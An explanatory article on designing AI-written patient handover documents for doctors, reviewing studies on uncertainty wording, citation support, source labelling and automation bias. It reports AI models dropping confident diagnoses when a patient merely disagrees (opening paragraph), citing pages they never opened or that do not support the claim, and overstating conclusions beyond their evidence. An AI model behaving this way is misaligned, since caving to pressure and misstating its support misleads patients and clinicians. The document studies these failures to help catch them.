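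The models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are behind the free versions of two popular chatbots. When the simulated patient simply expressed doubt, these two changed their leading diagnosis in about 48% and 63% of conversations. Some of these changes were ordinary drift, since the two models also changed their diagnosis in about 8% and 20% of conversations when the patient accepted it and asked only practical questions. The rates may also be lower in real use, because the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning and real patients may object less persistently. But a high confidence rating was only a limited sign that a model would keep its diagnosis. When the simulated patient expressed doubt, the models gave up between 27% and 94% of the diagnoses they had rated 5 out of 5.

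A doctor who sees only the final diagnosis can't tell that the model changed its answer after the patient disagreed. The handover document could include a line such as "First suggestion: asthma. Changed to heart failure after the patient disagreed; no new symptoms." A developer could also have the model redo the list of possible diagnoses from the recorded facts, without seeing the patient's argument. Either would be simple to build, though nobody seems to have tested whether it helps.

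### What readers infer from an explanation

Readers who see no confidence figure still form an impression of how sure the AI is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how accurate that impression is. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which participants never saw. The table shows how well the estimates and the probabilities each separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

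| Model | Model's internal probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models could identify doubtful answers fairly well, but their explanations gave readers almost no indication of which answers those were. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers trusted longer explanations more but were no better at spotting wrong answers (0.54 with the long version, 0.57 with the shortest). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people treat length as a sign of quality. Developers may have made the problem worse by training models on the answers people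 prefer, which tend to be long and detailed.

Readers' estimates of how likely an answer was to be right also rose with the wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". To simulate a system that chose the phrase according to the model's internal probability, the researchers then kept only the responses in which the two happened to match. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more successfully.

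However, participants' own answers to the questions did not improve. They mostly lacked the knowledge to find the right answer, even when they suspected the model was wrong. A doctor often has that knowledge and can examine the patient, so honest wording might be more useful to a doctor than to these participants. This is a guess, because the 301 participants were members of the public and the models are now old. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers, but self-assessed knowledge of school physics is a poor stand-in for medical training.

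The safest way to handle the length effect in a handover document is to give each possible explanation about the same space. If the document gives ramipril a paragraph and lung disease a line, the doctor may take the difference to mean that ramipril is the more likely cause, when there may simply have been more to say about it.

### Words or numbers?

Two readers can agree that something is "likely" while one has 55% in mind and the other 85%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, tries to prevent this by defining its terms, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. But in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and colleagues found that members of the public in 24 countries read the panel's phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical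 range beside the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

That is a reason to print both the word and the number, for example "unlikely (about 10%)". The readers in that survey were not doctors, but a doctor unfamiliar with the patient's chatbot has no better way of knowing what "unlikely" means in its output. Small changes in phrasing can matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

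A number such as "10%" can also be ambiguous. It may mean that one in ten patients with these symptoms has the condition, which a doctor can compare with published studies or experience. Or it may be the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, which a doctor can't check and which, on the evidence above, is often too high when the model reports high confidence. The document should print the first kind with its source and the group of patients it describes. It is best to leave out the second kind until the developer can show that it is calibrated for similar patients.

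### Showing scores to the person who decides

There is very little evidence on whether doctors can use a model's uncertainty scores to decide what to check. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a study in which five medical experts looked at images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. When the model was wrong, the experts agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses.

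The experts always saw uncertainty scores, so the study doesn't show whether they would have done better or worse without them. Some wrong classifications also had low uncertainty scores, and an expert who trusted the scores would naturally have agreed with those classifications. The study shows that scores don't prevent mistakes, but the scores themselves may have contributed to some of them.

Villavicencio and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 192 laypeople, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI. The AI was wrong on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty scores, another saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw doubtful words shaded red. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% and was highest in the first group.

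The more detailed displays had side effects. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often (73.0%, compared with 67.4% without scores). Those who saw a score for each step opened the linked sources less often (for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%), perhaps because they felt the scores made checking unnecessary. The scores came from a small, older OpenAI model and were often too high, so better ones might have helped. Doctors may also be less easily reassured. Still, the experiment is a reason not to scatter percentages through a handover document in the hope that more detail will make readers more careful.

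### A "possible" diagnosis can outlive its evidence

If an AI avoids false confidence by listing many diagnoses as possible, someone has to deal with each one, and the next reader may repeat any of them.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested what happens when AI-written text enters a hospital record and another AI model later summarises that record. It used 300 hospital admissions that predated AI-written notes. The readers were all language models, so the results do not show how doctors would react. They are still relevant because hospitals increasingly use AI to summarise records, and a doctor may add a patient's handover document to the record.

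In one experiment, researchers selected a diagnosis missing from the record, had a model add it to an existing note as an open possibility, then checked whether the next model's summary mentioned it. The main reader model repeated 24.6% of the added diagnoses that often accompany the patient's illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Across six reader models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second.

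The models almost never turned "possible" into "confirmed", but their summaries didn't indicate that the possibility had no support. Standard measures of summary quality barely changed. The most accurate models tended to repeat more of these unsupported possibilities, presumably because they left out less of everything.

A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. These are small numbers from one reviewer, but they suggest that hedging does not make an unsupported diagnosis harmless.

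The paper also gives an example of a hedge that is easy to misread. When a patient keeps asking whether a cancer has returned, the doctor may write that this is unlikely only because the patient asked, and a model may then treat the note as a sign that the doctor is actively considering a recurrence. Patients often ask chatbots about the illness they fear most, so a handover document could easily cause the same confusion. It should record "Patient is worried about cancer" as a concern and list cancer as a possible explanation only if a symptom or test result points to it.

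A second experiment tested redundant text by filling up to half of the record with AI-written summaries of earlier notes. For comparison, the researchers inserted the same amount of copied human text or standard boilerplate. When half the record was redundant, another model rated the main reader's output 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, with AI summaries than with snippets of copied text.

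That effect is modest, about half the normal variation between two attempts by the same model, but all seven readers scored somewhat lower on similarity to the doctor's own summary. The inserted summaries seem to have led the readers to include more claims that the doctor had left out. AI wording did not cause the drop, because scores did not suffer when a model rephrased the copied notes. Patients who talk to a chatbot several times before a visit could produce several overlapping summaries. It would be better for each new summary to replace the last one in the record.

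### Naming the finding that would settle it

An uncertain diagnosis is most useful to a doctor when it comes with something to look for. If 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a particular condition, the document could give that figure and also name a finding that would make the condition more or less likely.

Doctors measure the strength of a finding with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the finding is among people who have the condition as among people who don't. To use it, a doctor converts the probability of the condition into odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts back. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. If the finding is present and its likelihood ratio is 6, the odds rise to 0.67, a probability of 40%. If the finding is absent and the ratio for its absence is 0.2, the odds fall to 0.022, a probability of about 2%.

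The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary patients.

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Do not have it | 124 | 776 | 900 |
| Total | 207 | 793 | 1,000 |

Of the 207 patients with the finding, 83 (40%) have the condition, compared with 17 (2%) of the 793 without it. A doctor might order a scan at 40% and wait at 2%, so a check that may take a minute could decide the next step. The document could read: "About 10% of patients with these symptoms have this condition. Tenderness here would raise that to about 40%, and its absence would lower it to about 2%. The patient has not yet been examined for this."

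The usual disclaimer, by contrast, says only that AI can make mistakes and that the user should consult a professional. Villavicencio and colleagues note that all the major chatbots display such warnings and that people often accept wrong answers anyway. The warning makes even less sense on a handover document, because the reader is the professional. It is also the same on every page, so it can't show the doctor which sentence is doubtful. A caution attached to most mentions of medicines, like the one from the Sichuan chatbot, has much the same weakness.

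If the AI has already asked the patient for the deciding facts, the findings left to list in the document are mostly those that need an examination, a test or a medical record. If no single finding would change the assessment much, the AI can say so in the document, which saves the doctor from looking for one.

### Do the numbers lend false precision?

A doctor could reasonably object that "40%" looks more exact than it is. The 10% may come from a hospital clinic where patients are sicker than those at a family practice. Studies may also report different likelihood ratios for the same finding, partly because doctors examine patients differently. And a model may have invented either number.

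Varying the starting figure shows how much this matters.

| Starting probability | If the finding is present | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 1% |
| 10% | 40% | 2% |
| 20% | 60% | 5% |

The probability ranges from 24% to 60% when the finding is present, so printing "40%" alone would be misleading. But the advice to check for the finding holds in every row, and the probability is never above 5% when the finding is absent. The document can give the range, or leave out the final figures and write "present: much more likely; absent: unlikely". This loses little, because the part the doctor will use is the name of the finding.

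The objection is stronger when the AI combines several findings. Multiplying two likelihood ratios of 6 raises a probability of 10% to 80%, but the result is valid only if the findings are independent both among people with the condition and among people without it. Fever and sweating, for instance, often occur together, so the second adds less evidence than its ratio suggests. Multiplying their ratios anyway would give too high a probability, even if each ratio were correct. The document should name the one or two most useful findings and let the doctor combine them.

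An invented figure is the hardest error to catch because it looks like a real one. If the AI can't cite a study for a probability, it should leave out the number and describe the finding in words. For the man with the cough, "Ramipril would not explain the weight loss" is enough.

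## How can the expert tell where each statement came from?

The specimen page for the man with the cough noted that the dose of one medicine came from its box and the dose of the other from his memory. Most chatbot answers have no such notes, so the doctor cannot tell what kind of source each statement came from.

### One sentence with five possible sources

Suppose a 58-year-old smoker sees a doctor about breathlessness, and the handover document includes "has had asthma since childhood". If that is true, asthma becomes a more likely explanation for the breathlessness. How much the doctor should rely on the statement depends on where it came from.

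| Source | What the model had | What the doctor still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's words | "I've had asthma since I was a kid." | Who made the diagnosis, and whether anyone tested for it |
| Uploaded record | Clinic letter, May 1979: "asthma, age 10" | Whether a later doctor changed the diagnosis |
| Device reading | Home peak-flow meter, which measures how fast he can breathe out: 310 litres a minute on 2 December 2026 | Anything about his childhood |
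| Published source | A guideline stating that asthma often starts in childhood | Whether this patient had it |
| Model's inference | He mentioned an inhaler at school, so the model assumed asthma | What the inhaler was for |

No source is best for every fact. A record is usually better than memory for the date of a scan, but the patient knows better whether he still takes a tablet. Two sources that agree may also have the same origin. If the 1979 letter only repeated what his mother told the clinic, it adds little to what he says now.

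Some sentences need splitting before anyone can label their sources. For example, "Long-standing asthma, now poorly controlled" combines the patient's history with the model's judgement. If the two are on separate lines, each labelled with its source, the doctor can accept the history and question the judgement.

### What else belongs in the record

An answer can be misleading without its question. A patient who brings up childhood asthma unprompted gives stronger evidence than one who replies "yes" when a chatbot suggests it. The document should show the question beside the answer wherever the chatbot introduced the idea.

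The model's name and the date matter because products differ in where they get their answers. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to models released in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. One patient could get an answer based on pages the model had just found, while another who typed the same question got an answer based on what the model learned in training. The document should state whether the model searched the web.

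The output should also list which files the model read and which it did not, counting a file as read only if the model opened it rather than just seeing an extract. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined 65 research reports from each of two models. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, or about 100 words, so it could easily miss a qualification further down the page. For a patient's upload, a useful entry would be "Discharge letter: pages 1 to 4 read, page 5 illegible. Scan images not opened."

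If the patient edits a line, the software should record the edited wording as a new statement from the patient, with its own date. Otherwise the line still links to a passage that no longer matches it.

### Links to the transcript or record

The software can divide the transcript and any uploaded records into numbered passages. The model then writes each statement with the numbers of the passages it used, and the software checks that those passages exist. When the doctor taps a statement, the passage opens. The g-AMIE screen puts the whole transcript beside the note, but without a link the doctor has to search for the right line. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic already offers developers a feature whose references point to the exact characters in a source document.

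Hospitals have started to link statements in AI outputs to their sources. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors at the New York hospital system edited a smaller share of AI-written discharge summaries, but senior doctors then flagged more inaccuracies in those drafts. This looks like automation bias, which is accepting a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement would have been better. The hospital responded by linking every fact in its AI summaries to a source.

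epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a ten-week pilot of another hospital tool, MedAgentBrief, which also linked each statement to its source note. Doctors rarely reported made-up content (2%) and never reported a citation error. That is encouraging, but doctors can only report the errors they notice. TechTarget, in an account of what appears to be the same pilot, gives the number of summaries with safety feedback as 100, out of 1,274 that the tool produced.

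Doctors in the pilot noticed missing items, including events that occurred after the overnight draft, laboratory results stored outside the clinical notes, and details the model had not identified as important. Links cannot reveal an omission because there is no statement to attach them to.

A link can also hide a disagreement. If one clinic letter records asthma and a later one records bronchitis, a statement linked only to the first letter looks fully supported. The document should link to the conflicting passage as well. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, 87.5% of physicians said the AI summaries they tested would save them time, but only 62.1% of ratings were favourable about how well the summaries highlighted ambiguous or inconsistent information.

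### Quoting the patient

A quotation lets the doctor see the patient's wording without opening anything, and it preserves ambiguous words, such as "dead" to describe an arm. Software can also check the quotation. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule on biomedical text, which requires a model to back its decision with a verbatim quote that a program can verify.

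An exact match proves that the words are in the source, but not that the model interpreted them correctly. Suppose the patient typed "My brother has had asthma since he was a kid." The quote "has had asthma since he was a kid" would pass the check and attribute the brother's asthma to the patient. Quoting whole sentences would prevent this mistake, but even a perfect quotation shows only what the patient said, which may be wrong.

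### Does the cited page exist?

General medical statements need a different kind of source, usually a guideline or a study. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about such a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation.

Invented sources are the best-known problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten AI systems, mostly from 2025 or earlier. It counted an address as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented, depending on the system, though this would include real pages that no longer open and were never archived. In a separate test of three models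 across 32 fields, health was consistently a weak area. The share of health links that did not work was 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The problem of broken links is largely fixable. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links before answering, the share of links confirmed as broken fell from between 4.9% and 16.0% to below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20%, often because websites block automated visitors. Newer models may also invent fewer links, since Amani and colleagues put the share at 1% to 2%.

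References to journal articles can be real but still hard to find. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined 2,736 references that the chatbot gave for orthopaedic recommendations. It found that 7.13% were fabricated and 49.34% were correct in every detail. The most common error, in 37.28% of references, was a wrong PMID, the number that identifies an article in the PubMed database. A doctor who searches by that number may find a different article or nothing.

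*Trust, truth and transparency* found that four of nine chatbots gave no references for surgical information by default, but all nine gave them when asked. A developer can therefore get references into a handover document with a simple instruction, though this will not make the references accurate.

### Does the page support the statement?

A working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes an earlier evaluation, SourceCheckup, that compared medical statements with the sources models cited for them. SourceCheckup found that some valid links did not fully support the statements, even when the model had retrieved documents before answering.

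Research from 2026 confirms this for newer systems. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September and checked the AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above the search results. Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC had 14 models write research reports on a range of topics. Amani and colleagues analysed real conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, as well as 1,000 test prompts.

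| Study | What it tested | Who judged support | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 cited statements | A small AI classifier, which agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements | 47.1%, or about 56.7% after correcting for the classifier's errors |
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentences with citations in research reports | An AI model, adjusted after people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements | 39% to 77% for the leading companies' models |
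| Amani and colleagues | All claims in answers that used web search | AI models, which agreed with people on 93% of a sample | 30% to 46% by the citation next to the claim |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Amani and colleagues' figures are the lowest partly because they include claims with no citation. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. The citation may not have been intended for all of them, although a reader could easily make the same assumption. In Agnoli and colleagues' sample of 100 statements, people judged 67% to be supported, compared with the classifier's 54%. Even on the higher figures, a doctor who opened a citation would often find that the page did not support the statement.

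In one of Agnoli and colleagues' examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The answer told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Overviews also had no sources for 17.6% of the questions that the researchers classed as high-risk, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones. Question length may partly explain this gap, which was smaller among short questions.

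As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on a model's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that had support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a quick look at the sources would not have exposed the decline.

The source of a claim may not be among the citations. Amani and colleagues found that 14% to 53% of claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were based on pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. At least 15% to 20% were not based on anything the search had found, and presumably came from the model's training.

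### Are supported statements more accurate?

In Agnoli and colleagues' study, answers with better-supported statements did not score higher on physicians' criteria. Answers without citations did about as well as those with citations (40.4% versus 39.2% of the available points for accuracy and completeness). By contrast, Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy when the adjacent citation supported them, and 2.84 when nothing in the search results did.

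Both results can be right because Agnoli and colleagues scored whole answers, while Amani and colleagues rated individual claims. Missing content, which citations can't supply, accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost in Agnoli's study. A source's support for a statement is therefore some evidence that the statement is true, but the presence of citations is not evidence that the whole answer is good.

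In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors described checking an AI answer by looking at how reliable its references were, which gave them a sense of security. But a reliable source may not contain the claim attributed to it, and this check doesn't test for that.

### When the statement is stronger than its source

A cited page can support only part of a claim. For example, a study might find that a drug helped adults with severe asthma, while a summary might say that it helps people with asthma. Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing, and measured it in research reports by seven AI systems. For each main conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for limits and contradictions. An AI judge then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence.

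On every set of questions, at least 22% of each system's conclusions were materially too strong. For Gemini Deep Research, the figure was 85% to 93%. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's warnings in a sample of 73 claims. The questions were about research topics, not patients, but a model that summarises a guideline for a doctor could drop a condition in the same way.

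Singha Roy and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They gave two of the models the full text of the documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of overly strong conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. Making only one of these changes had much less effect.

A handover document works best when it cites few outside sources and quotes the relevant sentence from each. A doctor does not need a reference to know that ramipril can cause a cough. If a recent guideline change could affect the decision, the document should cite it and give its date and the patients it covers.

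### Labels that hospital software can read

If a handover document enters a hospital's records, its source labels should go with it. Many hospitals exchange records using FHIR, a standard from the organisation HL7 that divides a record into items called resources, such as one test result or one care plan. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* sets out how to mark resources that AI has produced or changed. It is a working version that HL7 has not officially published.

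The guide requires a short code, AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), on every resource that AI has influenced. The code doesn't show how much of the resource came from AI or whether a clinician reviewed it. Software can add a second label to a particular element, such as an AI-written diagnosis in a report that a person otherwise wrote.

A separate Provenance resource can record the model and its version, the prompts, the patient data the model received, the time, and who checked the output. In the example *HL7's Provenance AI Generated Lab Results*, an AI system extracted laboratory results from a PDF. With such a record, a doctor who doubts a value knows to check the original PDF. But Provenance is optional, so AI may have been involved even when there is no such record.

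These records show what a system reported about its own work, and a diagnosis with a complete Provenance record can still be wrong. The required code also helps little with a handover document, because AI wrote the whole document. It is more useful to distinguish the patient's statements from the model's inferences, which requires labels on individual elements.

A printout or screenshot loses hidden codes and links, and most patients will not deliver the document in a form that keeps them. The visible text therefore needs short source labels, such as "patient, message 4" or "clinic letter, May 1979, page 2".

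### The cost of sharing the whole conversation

The full transcript is the most complete evidence of what the patient said, but a doctor reading 240 words a minute would need about 19 minutes to get through 15 pages of 300 words each. Much of the transcript is the chatbot's writing. A list of only the patient's messages would usually be far shorter and still let the doctor see what the patient asked and what the summary left out.

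Transcripts also expose private matters. Someone who asks about a cough may later ask about drinking, debt or a partner's infection. Many health questions appear to concern another person, based on Microsoft's data, and that person may not have agreed to share anything. HL7 warns that prompts can contain sensitive information and need protection. Sharing a transcript can also raise confidentiality questions in legal matters.

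The patient could instead share the summary with the linked passages, each with a sentence or two of context, and keep the rest available on their phone. They should be able to remove a passage, but the document should then mark the statement linked to it as "source withheld by patient". The doctor can then ask about the passage or do without it.

### Does an "AI-generated" label make experts check more?

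The best evidence comes from software engineering. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. For each reviewer, they randomly varied whether a piece came with a note that its author had used AI, and whether the author was junior or senior.

The AI note had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments reviewers left. The engineers did not discount the work or, as far as the comments show, check it more closely. Some may have missed the note, although 28 of 238 pieces of written feedback mentioned AI when it was present, compared with 7 of 236 when a note said the author had not used AI. Reviewers did rate identical code lower when it was attributed to a junior engineer.

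Butler and colleagues cite other research that did find a penalty. At a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, but the effect came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Nearly all the Microsoft engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that readers judged content less accurate when it carried an AI label. Doctors who rarely use AI might also discount a labelled document, including the parts that are the patient's own words.

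None of this shows that a label helps experts find errors. Butler and colleagues counted comments, not the bugs reviewers caught, and their label described a human author who had used AI and remained responsible for the code. A patient cannot take that responsibility for a diagnosis. The document should still disclose that AI wrote it, but a general label has the same weakness as the usual disclaimer. If the document also says "inferred from an inhaler at school" beside the word "asthma", the doctor knows what to ask the patient.

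## Do a stated conclusion and its reasoning help the expert to check?

A doctor who reads "asthma" in the document about the breathless smoker may look mainly for signs of asthma and stop after finding some, even when the document labels it as the model's inference. This is anchoring. Unlike automation bias, which is specific to advice from machines, anchoring can be caused by any first opinion, including a colleague's or the doctor's own.

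The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, the doctor follows wrong advice, for example by treating asthma that the patient does not have. In an error of omission, the doctor fails to act because the system did not prompt them to, for example by overlooking heart failure because the AI's list of causes left it out.

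### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement of automation bias, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

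| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in ordinary practice, because the researchers first built the radiologists' trust and then made 30% of the suggestions wrong. The table also compares good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any.

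Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, summarised in NEJM Clinician, of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% of each group consulted the chatbot, and the physicians given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

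The newsletter AI-Rx reports scores of 84.9% for one group and 14 percentage points less for the other, and attributes the gap to "AI exposure". But both groups had access to AI. The gap may come partly from good advice raising the first group's scores and partly from bad advice lowering the second's. It was probably wider among those who consulted the chatbot, since the others never saw the errors.

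*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, and wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the level without AI. The review adds that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. A family doctor may therefore be more likely than a neurologist to accept a chatbot's wrong opinion on a rare nerve disorder.

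### When the AI does better than the doctor

Doctors can also give good advice too little weight. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. Those who could use a chatbot as well as conventional resources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

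*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases to test a more structured way of working. The 70 participants, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work alongside a doctor. The model listed five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, then produced a table that combined its diagnoses with the doctor's and gave evidence for and against each.

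The researchers randomly assigned doctors to see the AI's analysis either before or after writing their own. Those who saw it afterward then revised or kept their answers.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors, before seeing any AI advice | 75% |
| The same doctors, after seeing it | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

The doctors' scores rose whether or not they saw the AI's analysis first. The three-point difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, which was significant.

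Anchoring could still be harmful. The AI scored 12 points higher than the unaided doctors, so being drawn towards its answer would usually have helped them. Nobody inserted errors into the AI's advice, so the trial cannot show which order protects better when the AI is wrong. In the group that answered first, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw the AI's advice and fell in 12 (8% of the group's cases).

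Doctors also need time to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the doctor answered first and 631 when the AI did. The 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to a statistically significant 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. PreA's specialists had only three or four minutes for a whole consultation.

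### The AI anchors too

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's answers influenced the AI's. They examined 58 cases, half from each group. When the AI had not seen the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases. When it had seen them, the figure was 48%, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard them and analyse the case independently. A gap this large is hard to explain by doctors in the first group reading the AI's list and choosing to add something different, though that may account for some of it.

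A patient who types "I think it's my gallbladder" may influence a chatbot in the same way. If the summary then lists gallbladder disease first, the doctor could take this as a second opinion that supports the patient's, even though the chatbot is partly repeating the patient's guess. Having the model write the list from the recorded facts alone would help here, as it would when a patient disputes a diagnosis. The patient's theory should still appear on the first page, in the patient's own words.

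### Did PreA's doctors copy its diagnoses?

Tao and colleagues developed PreA, the waiting-room chatbot whose reports included possible diagnoses. To look for signs of automation bias in the doctors' notes, they trained a classifier to distinguish notes about patients who had used PreA from notes about patients who had not. They reasoned that the two sets would differ if doctors had adopted the AI's content.

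The classifier was no better than a coin toss at identifying the notes about PreA patients. Its F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its "PreA" labels that were correct, was 0.57. Of the 876 notes, 576 (66%) were about PreA patients, so a coin toss would find half of the PreA notes, and 66% of its "PreA" labels would be correct. The coin toss's F1 score would be 2 × 0.66 × 0.5 / (0.66 + 0.5), or 0.57.

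Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the AI's content. It is good evidence that doctors did not copy whole passages, but showing the report only on the patient's phone had already made that difficult. A doctor who took just the diagnosis from the report, such as "gastritis", would still write a note that looked like any other doctor's.

The classifier could also have missed a change in diagnoses. Random assignment gave the groups a similar mix of illnesses, so the two sets of notes could look much alike even if PreA led some doctors to switch from one common diagnosis to another. Tao and colleagues also found no significant difference in the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments. That makes it less likely that doctors ordered everything PreA suggested, but switching diagnoses wouldn't change the number. An effect as small as the 2.7-point rise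 in testing in the Sichuan experiment would be very hard to detect in 876 notes.

Many notes also contained no doctor's diagnosis to compare with PreA's. At most 5.7% of cases disagreed, so leaving those notes out raises the agreement on diagnoses from 66.7% to at least 92% (66.7 / 72.4). Agreement could be that high because doctors adopted PreA's diagnoses, but also because PreA was usually right or the scoring was generous. A doctor's diagnosis could count as agreement if it matched any accepted alternative on PreA's list.

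The researchers could have helped separate these explanations by having patients in the comparison group use PreA too, keeping the reports from their doctors, and measuring how often the diagnoses still agreed. If agreement was 92% with the report and 75% without it, the report would have changed many diagnoses, but if it was 92% in both groups, the report would have changed few. The registered trial by Chitla and colleagues, which compares summaries with and without a diagnosis, can test this more directly.

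### When reviewers make a good draft worse

The doctors who reviewed notes from g-AMIE, Google's history-taking chatbot, could edit its diagnoses before approving them. Vedadi and colleagues report that, across 60 invented cases, these edits improved diagnostic quality in 4, reduced it in 13 and left it about the same in 43.

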